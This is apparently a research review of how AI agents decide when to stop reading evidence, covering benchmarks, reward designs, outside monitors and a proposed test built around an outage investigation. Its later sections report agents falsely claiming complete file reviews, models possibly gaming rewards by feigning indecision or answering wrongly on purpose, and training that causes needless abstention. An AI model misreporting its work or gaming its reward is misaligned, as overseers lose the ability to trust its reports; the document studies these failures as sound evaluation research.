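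*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that write documentation, cites SeekBench for a premature-answer rate of 76.5%. The figure appears in an appendix to Shao and colleagues' paper, as the share of runs in which trained agents answered before reaching good evidence. But it conflicts with the paper's tables, where the four trained agents range from 22.6% to 46.1%, possibly because it uses a different denominator. The 35.3% figure is safer to cite because it has a stated definition.

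Small search agents often stop too soon. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) reports that on 51%, 64% and 79% of questions in three datasets, a 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before the text it had retrieved passed an automatic check for whether it covered the question. Failing that check doesn't prove that the evidence was insufficient, and today's best agents are far stronger than this one.

### Searching on after the source has failed

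The opposite mistake is to keep searching when it can't help. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* describes a test in which agents answered two-step questions using a search tool that the researchers could break, making it return paragraphs from unrelated questions. At each step, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the latest result was useful, then watched what the original did.

The agents recognized a broken tool's results as useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions, and Qwen3-8B did so on only one of 292. Left to decide for itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered just one question at that point, but when the software made it answer, it got 114 of 284 right from memory.

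An agent that used its own judgments would become more likely to stop as useless results piled up. To test whether agents do this, the researchers compared two situations at the same step: one where the agent had judged every result so far useless, and one where it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The four open models were 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to answer when every result had looked useless. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that already has something useful has some reason to answer.

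Continuing was partly reasonable, because the basic prompt mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor any penalty for not answering. But when the prompt stated both, the smaller models answered mostly on their last permitted action. Doubling the limit to sixteen moved their answers to the sixteenth action, so they were timing their answers by the limit rather than the evidence. Showing agents a running count of their own useless results didn't fix this either.

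A software rule worked better. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software removed every option except answering. Average success over a mix of working, failing and recovering tools rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted. Its overall gain was too small to be sure of, but its success with a tool that never recovered rose from 40% to 51%.

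Reasoning again made a model stop sooner, but often too soon. When the tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions from memory with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on still answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

An agent can't answer the outage question from memory, because no model has memorized the shop's server log. If its log search keeps returning staff rotas, it should try another way of searching or report that it can't tell. When the researchers offered a slower backup tool, the two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched to it in only 17% of questions by its fourth action.

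### Asking for too little

Some agents stop too early because they don't ask for what they need. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case in its benchmark, OncoRounds, has three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, the model requests findings one at a time and then commits to a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

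The best model scored 68.1%. Models obtained about 57% of the available findings in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when some requested only one or two items. They often left the genetic results unread, although the exact diagnosis and the treatment depended on them. An agent that did the same with the outage folder would read the diagram and the complaints carefully but skip the log.

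Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. The difference in information obtained accounts for about half the variation in scores, but this doesn't prove that reading more would have helped any particular model. A stronger model is probably better at both choosing what to request and interpreting it.

Braitsch and colleagues also point to anchoring, since 66% of diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round were still not fully correct in the last. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the last round required a more exact diagnosis. Half of the diagnoses that were fully correct in the first round were also no longer fully correct in the last, mostly because the model kept the right disease but did not add its genetic subtype.

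A supervisor reading the agent's explanations could easily miss the problem. On a standard rubric for clinical reasoning, 91% of the written reasoning scored as high quality. A model can argue well from the findings it has without mentioning the ones it didn't request.

### When the evidence cannot settle the question

An agent that has read all the available evidence may still need to recognise that the evidence isn't enough. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested this in five models. They removed the right option from medical exam questions and told the models to abstain if no option fitted. The models still picked an option about 70% of the time. An instruction stressing caution lowered this to about 48%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions except in Grok 3.

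The test measures abstention rather than the ability to tell when to stop reading, because these models had nothing further to read. It also withheld the correct answer rather than evidence, so a model could have known the right diagnosis and chosen the nearest option on the list.

The tests on open-ended health questions are closer to an agent's work. When doctors thought a question left out important context but showed no sign of danger, the models still gave specific advice in 73% to 96% of cases. When context was missing and there were signs of an emergency, they did so in only 5% to 36%. The models seem to respond more to signs of danger than to missing information. An agent might therefore take more care over a question that mentions lost sales than over a routine request for the cause, even if it lacks the same log in both cases.

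More data can make this problem worse. The unpredictable questions in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, by Pranav Aggarwal, were about whether a stock or cryptocurrency would be worth more on a later date. Giving models two past prices raised the percentage of these questions they answered from 6.5% to only 14.8%, while giving them the full panel of market indicators raised it to 54.0%.

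A full panel made models more likely to answer even when its figures were wrong. In a second experiment, models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. When Aggarwal replaced every figure on the full panel with one from a different date, they still answered 36.8% of the time. The effect varied widely between models. Three Claude models accounted for most of it, while four models never answered and three nearly always did.

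The 54.0% figure also overstates the problem. The prompt invited a "best directional probabilistic call", so a model that put the chance of a rise at 52% counted as having answered. If we count only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, the figure drops to 7.5%. The panel mostly led models to answer, and made them only slightly more confident. Even so, their probabilities scored worse than a constant 50% would have.

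Asking the models first whether anyone could know the answer cut the rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%. The same models answered almost perfectly on questions the panel did settle. An agent that has finished the outage folder could likewise check whether the documents are enough to establish the cause before it tries to name one.

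### When more text makes the answer worse

Reading more can also expose an agent to misleading evidence. In 318 of their cases, Feng and colleagues inserted a weak or strong version of an invented observation that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. With either version, the right diagnosis was still the only one that fitted all the evidence. When the observation came early, the strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one. Even after the models had seen the whole case, their belief in the wrong diagnosis was 4 to 13 points higher.

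The misleading observation also did harm when it came after the sufficiency point, when the models already had enough to answer. The strong version made the right diagnosis finish first less often, by 3.9 to 17.9 points. This result supports stopping early, because a model that had answered at the sufficiency point would never have seen the misleading observation, but only for an agent that can tell when it has reached that point.

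Irrelevant text can also change a model's response. Feng and colleagues gave a model the same observations, then either repeated an earlier one or added a remark such as a comment on the weather. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, though neither addition contained new evidence. In long contexts, models also recall less, as Anthropic describes, and early passages fade, as Veseli and colleagues measured. A rule to read 80,000 logs would expose an agent to all of these problems.

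When the set of records is small, however, the danger of a misleading document is a reason to read more. *DRNoise* (2026) sets 100 research tasks, such as finding which supplier held a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. No record states the answer, but two separate chains of records each imply it. The experimenters then add one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer.

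| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

When the collection included the false document, GPT-5.4 ran an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and found a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. It always found at least one true record it could check the false claim against, but it usually stopped searching before it had enough records to work out the answer. The engineer's message in the outage folder is a similar trap, because the engineer names a cause directly, while the log only implies that the cause is something else.

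The experimenters then gave GPT-5.4 all the original records for each task, about 16 on average, together with the false document. It answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly, compared with 12 in the matching run where it searched for itself. Both runs included the false document, but only in the search run did the model choose what to read and when to stop.

Some of the improvement came from the experimenters leaving out the thousands of unrelated pages that the other agent had to search through. The searching agent also saw only excerpts. But the gap is so large that it is still the best single piece of evidence for reading a small folder in full. Telling the searching agent to verify what it found raised its score only from 12 to 28. Specific instructions to check summaries against records raised it to 67 and 64, but someone can write those only if they already know what kind of trap to expect.

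Opening a document doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten agents small collections of invented documents and only three tool calls, and varied whether a wrong or a right document came first in the search results. Putting the wrong one first raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the agents. When the agents received all five relevant documents in full, nine of the ten showed no detectable order effect. This supports the *DRNoise* result but isn't a clean test of it, because the two tasks differ in more than who chose the reading.

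The agents failed in different ways when the wrong document came first. Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the runs in which it did not open the right document, and in none of the 58 runs in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. A rule to read everything would probably fix most of Claude's errors but few of MiniMax's. In exploratory tests, Xiao and Yu also found that prompting agents to open more opposing evidence was sometimes associated with lower accuracy.

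### When a rule to read everything wins

Requiring an agent to read everything works better than letting it decide when to stop if someone can list the relevant documents, they fit comfortably in the context, and the agent can use them once they are there. The outage folder meets the first two conditions, and testing the agent on a few old cases with known answers would show whether it meets the third. The requirement helps most when a plausible wrong answer is easy to find early, as it is in the outage folder and in *DRNoise*.

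Such a rule can help even when it ignores everything the agent has learned. *PRIME* (2026) compares agents that choose where to look for evidence with a procedure that checks every location in a fixed order. Choosing where to look helped on the tightest budgets. At twice the minimum budget, the fixed procedure scored 58.5 and the agent scored 48.8 because it stopped early. When the experimenters made the agent complete its checks, it scored 59.2, about the same as the fixed procedure, though the result varied with the model and the budget.

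The rule also needs to cover what an agent does once it has read everything. Claude Opus 4.8 saw every observation in the MEDEVM cases it never answered, so waiting longer could not have helped. In Aggarwal's tests, the models erred by answering a question that no document could settle. An agent that has read all the evidence should therefore have to either give a verdict or say explicitly that the evidence doesn't support one.

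It is better to let the agent decide when to stop reading if nobody can list the evidence, if most of it is irrelevant, or if the source has stopped working. Even then, the team can set limits on that decision. For the 80,000 logs, it could require the agent to find the time of the first payment error before naming a cause, and have software end a search after several useless results in a row. Between those limits, the agent would still have to judge when it had read enough, and nothing in these experiments suggests that telling it to be thorough would improve that judgment much.

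## How agents could be trained to hold off

Telling an agent to wait has only modest effects. Instructions to reason carefully did not remove the order effect in the legal judgments that Bessis and colleagues studied, and many MEDEVM models answered too early despite instructions to wait. Researchers have also tried training models to wait and adding software that can hold back their answers, mostly with small models and on tasks where the researchers already knew which evidence was decisive.

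### What ordinary rewards teach

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows the weakness of this score with an object hidden under one of four cups. After an agent has lifted two empty cups, the object could be under either of the other two. If the agent guesses now, it will be right half the time, and a lucky guess gets the same score as an answer given after a third lift. When the guess is wrong, the two sensible lifts before it are penalized too.

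Such a reward still favours checking over guessing. An agent that lifts a third cup will always be right, so over many attempts it earns twice as much as one that guesses. In the outage example, an agent that answers after two documents is right 89% of the time, compared with 96% for one that opens the server log before answering. A reward for accuracy alone therefore favours opening the log by only seven percentage points, and training may be slow to pick up such a small difference when early answers usually earn full marks.

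A penalty for each step can reverse the preference for holding off. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists a "shortest-path" reward that multiplies the score by a fixed factor for every step. In the outage example, answering at once becomes the better policy if each further document reduces the reward by more than about 7%. If the agent must also read the four documents that come before the log, a reduction of 1.5% per document is enough. These thresholds are inferences from invented numbers, not experimental results.

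Experiments have shown more clearly that final-answer rewards discourage abstention. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They then deleted the passages that contained the answers. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, the figure had fallen to between 3% and 14%. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer costs λ instead, answering beats abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds

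λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 puts this threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%.

However, the same training made the model better at finding evidence. When Yang and colleagues added eight copies of a false claim to the collection, the trained model found the original source for 15.9% of questions, compared with 7.1% for the untrained model. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding the final answer can teach an agent to guess when it should abstain, but it doesn't show that this reward makes the agent search less.

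### CaRT: pairs of nearly identical histories

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, teach a model when to stop by showing it pairs of histories that differ in one important respect. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^t × (1 if the agent stops at step t, otherwise 0) × r(answer at step t)

Here r is the quality of the answer and γ is a number above 0 and up to 1. At γ = 1 only quality counts, and lower values favour stopping sooner. The model doesn't calculate this sum. It learns from examples of decisions that should score well. For medical diagnosis, Liu and colleagues produce these as follows:

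1. GPT-4o plays both doctor and patient. After each exchange, Llama-3.1-8B makes 50 attempts at a diagnosis, and the share it gets right is the success rate. The researchers look for an exchange that raises this rate by at least 50 percentage points.
2. They remove that exchange and have GPT-4o ask a different question instead. They repeat this until the success rate is below 30%.
3. They label the original history "terminate" and the altered one "continue".
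4. GPT-4o receives each history with its label and writes a reason for the decision.
5. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learns to reproduce the reasons and decisions. This is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on worked examples. The researchers add earlier points from the conversations until 80% of the 4,780 examples say "continue".
6. In an optional last stage, reinforcement learning gives the model 1 point for stopping when the success rate is at least 50% or continuing when it is lower, and takes away 1 point otherwise.

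The pairs are meant to keep the model from learning shortcuts. Fine-tuning without them made the model more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, regardless of what it contained, while a model trained with them became much more likely to stop at the exchanges that made a diagnosis possible.

In mathematics, the model has to decide when to stop reasoning. Liu and colleagues took solutions to 2,000 problems, checked ten points in each, and labelled a point "terminate" if stopping there gave a higher success rate than continuing. Removing a single step seldom changed the outcome, so they removed longer stretches to build the altered histories.

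In diagnosis, CaRT clearly beat a fixed rule that stops after the same average number of questions, while the untrained model and ordinary fine-tuning only roughly matched such a rule. On unfamiliar skin cases, CaRT's advantage was smaller, but the other two did worse than the fixed rule. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, CaRT solved more problems with less text. The optional reinforcement learning lengthened both the diagnostic conversations and the mathematical reasoning, and it did not improve the mathematics results.

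The evidence is stronger for the pairs than for the written reasons. Adding reasons helped in the main tests, but it reduced the gain in a separate test where the model had to tell original histories from altered ones. The model was right 56.7% of the time before training, 84.9% after training on pairs alone, and 66.3% after training on pairs with reasons. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained with reasons had overfitted, meaning it had learned quirks of its training examples.

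A more serious limitation is that the success rate measures whether a guess tends to be right, not whether the evidence rules out the alternatives. If a release caused an outage, a model would probably name it correctly after two documents, and the procedure could label stopping there as correct. An untested proposal that might work better for incident reports is to use the label "terminate" only once the evidence excludes specific rival causes, and to create the altered history by replacing the decisive log with an equally long one from an unrelated server. Another limitation is that CaRT's trained model only decided when to stop, while other models asked the questions and made the diagnoses. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can learn to treat its own early leaning as provisional.

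### Rewarding the next step

Sin and colleagues reward each step according to the evidence the agent has at that moment. Their training tasks are games, so the program running each game can calculate the exact probability of every answer from what the agent has seen. It then scores each action by how likely an ideal player who knew those probabilities would be to choose it. In one game, the agent has to name the cup that hides an object. When two cups are left, lifting another scores about 0, while naming a cup scores −7.42 even if the object is there.

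Researchers trained three vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and counted an answer as premature if the evidence gave the leading answer a probability below 95%. In new rounds of the training games, the share of premature answers fell from 81–97% to 35–43%, and accuracy rose by 8 to 22 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 14 to 33 points on simulated kitchen tasks that the models had not trained on. On a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, though, 84% to 90% of answers were still premature.

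Training did not make the agents better at interpreting evidence. Given the same amount of evidence, they answered no more accurately than before, and they learned about as much from each step. Before each action, an agent listed the answers it still considered possible, and the main change was that trained agents acted on this list. When the evidence was insufficient and the list contained several answers, untrained agents answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, compared with 0.1% to 2.2% for trained agents.

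Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding only the accuracy of this list. In the one model they tested, accuracy on the training games stayed at the untrained level, and accuracy on the kitchen tasks fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. Rewarding the model for correctly stating that a question was still open didn't teach it to keep inquiring.

Nobody can calculate exact probabilities for an ordinary company folder. A team could instead generate artificial folders from known causes and known rules for what each cause leaves in the records. The improvement on the kitchen tasks gives some reason to expect that such training would carry over, but this proposal is also untested.

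#### Searching past the first answer

*EchoSpec* applies similar ideas to text. Eight paraphrases of one false claim overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that search agents had got right without them. The agents tended to stop once a passage stated an answer, much as an agent might stop at the engineer's message. When they retrieved the original source, they followed the false claim far less often.

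Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on successful searches by a larger model, which had received hints about what to look up. They then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, original source retrieved | 1 |
| Abstaining when the source is missing | 1 |
| Right answer without the source | 0.25 |
| Abstaining when an answer is available | 0 |
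| Wrong answer, or any answer when the source is missing | −0.1 |

The agent also earned up to 0.45 for finding relevant documents, whatever it answered.

With eight false copies in the collection, the 7-billion-parameter model now adopted the false claim on 28.9% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly, down from 58.8%. It found the original source for 25.8% of questions, up from 7.1%, but its accuracy was still only 16.7%.

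When the model got full reward for right answers given without the source, it adopted the false claim in 31.1% of cases, a change within the normal variation between training runs. Without the worked examples, it did so in 69.4% of cases. In this experiment, then, the examples of how to keep searching mattered much more than the reduced reward for lucky guesses. The penalty of 0.1 was also very mild. By the formula above, it makes answering worthwhile at any confidence over 9%. The penalty would have to exceed 8 to make an agent that is 89% sure prefer abstaining.

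#### Scoring individual searches

Other methods give credit for individual searches. *SIGHT* (2026) gives an agent 0.2 points if the evidence it extracted contains the right answer but its final answer is wrong. *OASES* (2026) scores each search by how much closer it brings the agent to the right answer, and subtracts points if the result misleads the agent.

Penalizing an agent for finding misleading evidence could discourage it from investigating properly. The release record makes the wrong explanation of the outage seem more likely, so an agent could lose points for opening it, even though any sound investigation would check it. Sin and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring actions against the evidence available at the time instead of the hidden truth.

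### Confidence that builds during reasoning

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, train models not to settle on an answer before they have reasoned. To measure premature confidence, they make a model answer several times at each of eleven evenly spaced points in its reasoning and record what share of those answers match its final one. They measure how consistently this share rises with a rank correlation, which equals 1 if the share increases at every point. They call the confidence premature if the correlation is below 0.4.

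Responses with premature confidence contained more flaws, but the difference varied widely. On commonsense questions, they averaged 0.47 flaws each, compared with 0.17 for other responses. On graduate-level science questions, the averages were 2.78 and 2.50. An easy question can also produce high confidence from the start, so early confidence doesn't prove that a particular response is bad.

During training, Gai and colleagues measure the share of forced answers that are correct at each of six points. They multiply the six shares by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, add the results, scale the total and subtract it from the usual training signal. If the share is 90% throughout, the sum is 0 and the signal doesn't change. If the share rises in equal steps from 0% to 100%, the sum is −0.7, and subtracting it adds a bonus. The method therefore favours responses in which the right answer emerges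 gradually.

On hard number puzzles, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 61.1%, and the share of flawed responses fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On easier puzzles, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. On science questions, the gains were 2.9 to 5.8 points for models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the AIME, a small model solved 13 of 30 problems at least once in 64 attempts, up from 11.

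Gai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the final answer makes premature confidence worse. When they trained a model this way on the puzzles, some versions stopped writing any reasoning before answering. But these tasks give the model everything it needs at the start, so nobody has shown that the training would make an agent open another document.

A model's probabilities can change when it has learned nothing, a different problem that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) address in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked models the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, leaving the earlier answers in the prompt. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised, whereas under Bayes' rule they should not have drifted.

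One remedy is to put a few independently generated answers in the prompt first. The other is to fine-tune the model so that its earlier probabilities move closer to its later, steadier ones. Both reduced the drift. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, using both together gave 77% accuracy, compared with 78% for asking directly, and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.7% to 6.7%. The gap didn't shrink in every combination, and Kim and colleagues warn that the training stabilises false beliefs as well as true ones.

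An agent with this training might drift less as it rereads its own notes. However, it should change its mind when it opens the log, and training for stability could interfere with that. A team could apply the training only to stretches where no new evidence arrives, though no one has tested this on a reading task.

### Training for the same verdict in any order

Training to reduce order effects has mostly focused on answer options and rankings. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) first tests Llama-3.1-8B on each training question with the options in different orders, and keeps only the questions whose answers change, because these are the most useful for training. It then evaluates models on all 24 orders of four options, and on both orders when a model compares two responses. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) studies how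 training changes order dependence in models that score items for ranking.

The same selection method could work for evidence. A team could shuffle the documents in many folders, keep the folders where the verdict changes, and reward the model for reaching the right verdict in every order. Rewarding consistency alone would not be enough, because a model that always blamed the release would be consistent. The team would also have to leave out cases where order carries information, such as an undated message thread. This is a proposal, since the training described above shuffled options rather than documents.

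Averaging a model's probabilities over several orders of the evidence requires no training. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) tested this on 3,059 factual items, each with 3 to 60 pieces of evidence. Averaging raised the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the target text by about 11% per token, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's by only about 1%. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) combines averaging with a fixed rule, under which the model answers if an estimate of the available information reaches a set level, and otherwise abstains or gathers more. Averaging multiplies the computation for every judgment by the number of orders, so training would probably be worthwhile for an agent that makes many judgments.

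### Checks outside the model

Without changing the model, software can also stop an agent from submitting an early answer. Feng and colleagues built such a system, EVD-HARNESS, for the MEDEVM diagnosis cases. They first used published case reports to compile a library of findings that distinguish diseases doctors easily confuse. As each observation arrives, the system retrieves relevant library pages, and the model either waits or proposes a diagnosis.

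When the agent proposes a diagnosis, the system calls the model again with a fresh context. The model must then explain why the evidence favours that diagnosis over its rivals, identify any missing information that could change the choice, and quote passages from the patient's record. Software checks that the quotations are exact. The system submits the diagnosis only if the model accepts it on this second call, the model finds no important gap, and the quotations pass the check.

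The table shows the results as percentages of all cases, without and with the system.

| Model | Correct | Answered too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 |

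The gains range from 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points, but not all of them come from waiting longer. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most because it began answering cases it had left open, while its rate of early answers hardly changed. Shuffling the evidence changed far fewer diagnoses, 0.9% to 4.5% instead of 28.5% to 44.5%.

Much of the benefit came from the library. In a test on 200 cases, Qwen3.8-27B answered too early 52.5% of the time with neither the library nor the second call, 47.0% with the second call alone, and 15.0% with both. Asking this model to check itself therefore helped only a little without outside information about which findings to look for. A team investigating outages would need something similar, such as a record of which facts distinguished one cause from another in past incidents.

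*Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds a check at the end of long searches. When the agent proposes to stop, another call to the same model, the auditor, tries to write an answer from the evidence the agent has kept. If something is missing or unsupported, the auditor names the gap and sends the agent back to search in a new direction.

On one benchmark, the full system kept 57.8% of the relevant documents, compared with 52.1% without the auditor. But most of the auditor's rejections did not lead to new evidence. In 1,277 cases, the agent had already retrieved every document that directly supported the answer. In the other 1,667, some were missing, and further searching found at least one of them only 347 times. Some of the 1,277 rejections may still have been useful, because an agent can retrieve a document and then fail to keep it.

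*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an outside monitor that can reopen a run after a research agent has declared it finished. The agent was trying to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts fires. It tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible, and an extra paragraph in its prompt did not stop this. In one run, the monitor made the agent try further combinations, and it then kept the original model. In another, the monitor blocked it from stopping at an improvement too small to distinguish from noise. These individual runs show that a monitor can make an agent continue, but not how often this produces a better answer.

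Outside checks are easier to adopt than training. They work with models a team can't retrain, and a supervisor can read the reason a check rejected an answer. But the check has to examine the evidence. Sin and colleagues found that simply rejecting an agent's first answer did not solve the problem, because the software could not assess whether the evidence was sufficient.

Checks can also supply training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their searching model on 1,132 responses GPT-5.5 had produced inside the system. The system then kept 65.1% of the relevant documents, up from 57.8%, and also improved on three other benchmarks. A team could start with an outside check and later train the model on the runs the check improved, while keeping the check in place.

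### Side effects of rewarding delay

#### Endless waiting

A reward scheme that heavily penalizes early answers may teach an agent to gather evidence for too long. In the scheme by Sin and colleagues, the penalty for an unnecessary step is very small compared with the penalty for answering too soon. On the visual puzzles, their trained agents used an average of 29 to 34 of the 35 permitted moves, although an ideal player needed fewer than 15. Poor searching probably explains many of the extra moves, since the agents usually still had insufficient evidence when they answered.

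Training data can counter this by including cases where stopping is right, as CaRT does. The decisive document should sometimes come early, or the model may learn to answer only near the end. An untested proposal is to penalize the agent for each document it opens after it has enough evidence to answer, and to count a run as a failure if it never answers an answerable question.

#### Needless abstention

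A penalty for wrong answers can make an agent give up on questions it could answer. In one version of EchoSpec's training, within 50 steps the model was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions, even with a penalty of only 0.1. The cause was a standard calculation that takes several attempts at one question, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. If three attempts are wrong and three abstain, the wrong ones get −1 and the abstentions get +1, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. Yang and colleagues fixed this by removing the division.

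Their final 7-billion-parameter model still abstained on 27.8% of questions when the source was available, and on only 37.6% when it was missing, so its abstentions depended only weakly on whether it had the source. One proposal is to train agents on pairs of folders that are identical except that one lacks the decisive document. The agent would get full reward only if it answered correctly from the complete folder and abstained on the other. No one has tested this reward.

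#### Higher cost

Waiting and checking use more computation. In one comparison, Harness-Search used about 260,000 tokens per task, while a simpler search system used 83,000 and found less than half as much of the evidence. A penalty on every step would reduce computation, but it could also make agents answer too early again. Penalizing only the steps after the sufficiency point would avoid this, at least in training cases where someone has marked that point.

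Two other methods limit wasteful searching. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a small, capped bonus for search effort, but only if the final answer earns some reward. This discourages pointless searches, but an agent can still get the bonus after a lucky guess, and it gets none for a careful search that ends in a wrong answer. *Search-G1* (2026) gives credit for relying on retrieved evidence only if the model could not have answered without searching. It reports competitive accuracy with fewer searches. A model couldn't identify the cause of an outage without searching, so this rule would still reward it for reading the logs.

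#### Hidden leanings

A model might also learn to look undecided. If the reward depends on its notes, it can write that several causes remain possible while still favouring the release. Similarly, under the method of Gai and colleagues, a model could increase its bonus by deliberately giving wrong answers when the trainer interrupts it early. Their results don't suggest that this happened on a large scale, since accuracy improved and the models more often acknowledged misleading hints that the researchers had planted. On the AIME, though, the share of responses acknowledging the hint rose only from 15.2% to 22.2%.

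The reward should therefore depend on how the verdict responds to evidence. A team could create two folders with the same first six documents, followed by a log in which payment errors begin before the release in one folder and just after it in the other. The agent would earn the reward only if it reached the right verdict in both. An agent that had already decided, without saying so, that the release was to blame would fail the first folder, while an agent that only leaned towards that view could pass both. The team should also keep forced-answer probes out of the reward, so that the model has no incentive to manipulate them and they remain useful for checking it. Both proposals still need testing.

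## How to test for suspended judgment in reading tasks

A laboratory that trains an agent to wait before judging, or adds software that blocks early answers, has to find out whether the agent now judges better or only answers later. It could test this with a few hundred folders like the one in the outage example. Researchers have already used most parts of this test, but the combination is a proposal.

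### Building the folders

Suppose the laboratory writes 200 folders, each containing eight short documents about an incident with a known cause. As in the training proposal, the folders come in pairs that differ only in when the errors in the server log begin. In one folder they begin before the release, and in the other they begin just after it, because the release caused them. An agent that always blames the release will be right exactly half the time.

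The laboratory then marks what an agent must have read to settle each question. In the outage folder, that is the log and any one document that gives the release time. *DeputyBench* (2026), which tests whether workplace agents make the necessary checks before they act, lists every minimal set of records that would settle each check. Without such a list, a test could penalise an agent for taking the release time from the engineer's message instead of the release record.

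Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in sets of files. They checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it, and that every listed file was necessary. The same checks would work for tests of suspended judgment.

### Changing one thing at a time

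In the basic version, software hands the agent one document at a time. After each document, the agent can ask for the next or give its final answer. Every folder goes through seven runs:

| Run | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Log seventh, question at the start, no interim answer |
| Identical rerun | Same as the baseline for half of the folders, same as the new order for the other half |
| New order | Other documents shuffled, log still seventh |
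| Early log | Log second, other documents in their usual order |
| Late question | Question appears only after the eighth document |
| Interim answer | Agent must name the likeliest cause, with a probability, after the fourth document |
| Unrelated question | Agent must answer a question about something else after the fourth document |

The shuffle keeps the log, the decisive document, in seventh place so that the test can separate the effect of its position from the effect of document order. The shuffle also has to keep the release record ahead of the log, or the sufficiency point would come later. A late log gives the agent six chances to answer too soon but leaves only one document after it to test for needless waiting, while an early log leaves six.

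The late question, borrowed from MINT, shows how well the agent judges the full set of evidence. The unrelated question is the control that Bessis and colleagues suggested, since asking for an interim answer also interrupts the reading. Two more runs would show whether answering partway widens the order effect, as it did in their legal cases: one with an interim answer and the new order, and one that exactly repeats an interim-answer run.

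In a tenth run, the agent gets a list of file names and chooses which files to read. If it does well when the software hands it the documents but badly when it chooses for itself, the problem is in how it searches. Ten runs for each of 200 folders make 2,000 runs, which is affordable with documents this short.

### Recording what the agent read

Testers can't rely on an agent's own account of what it has read. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review files in five scenarios, such as a security audit, where all the files fitted in the context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%.

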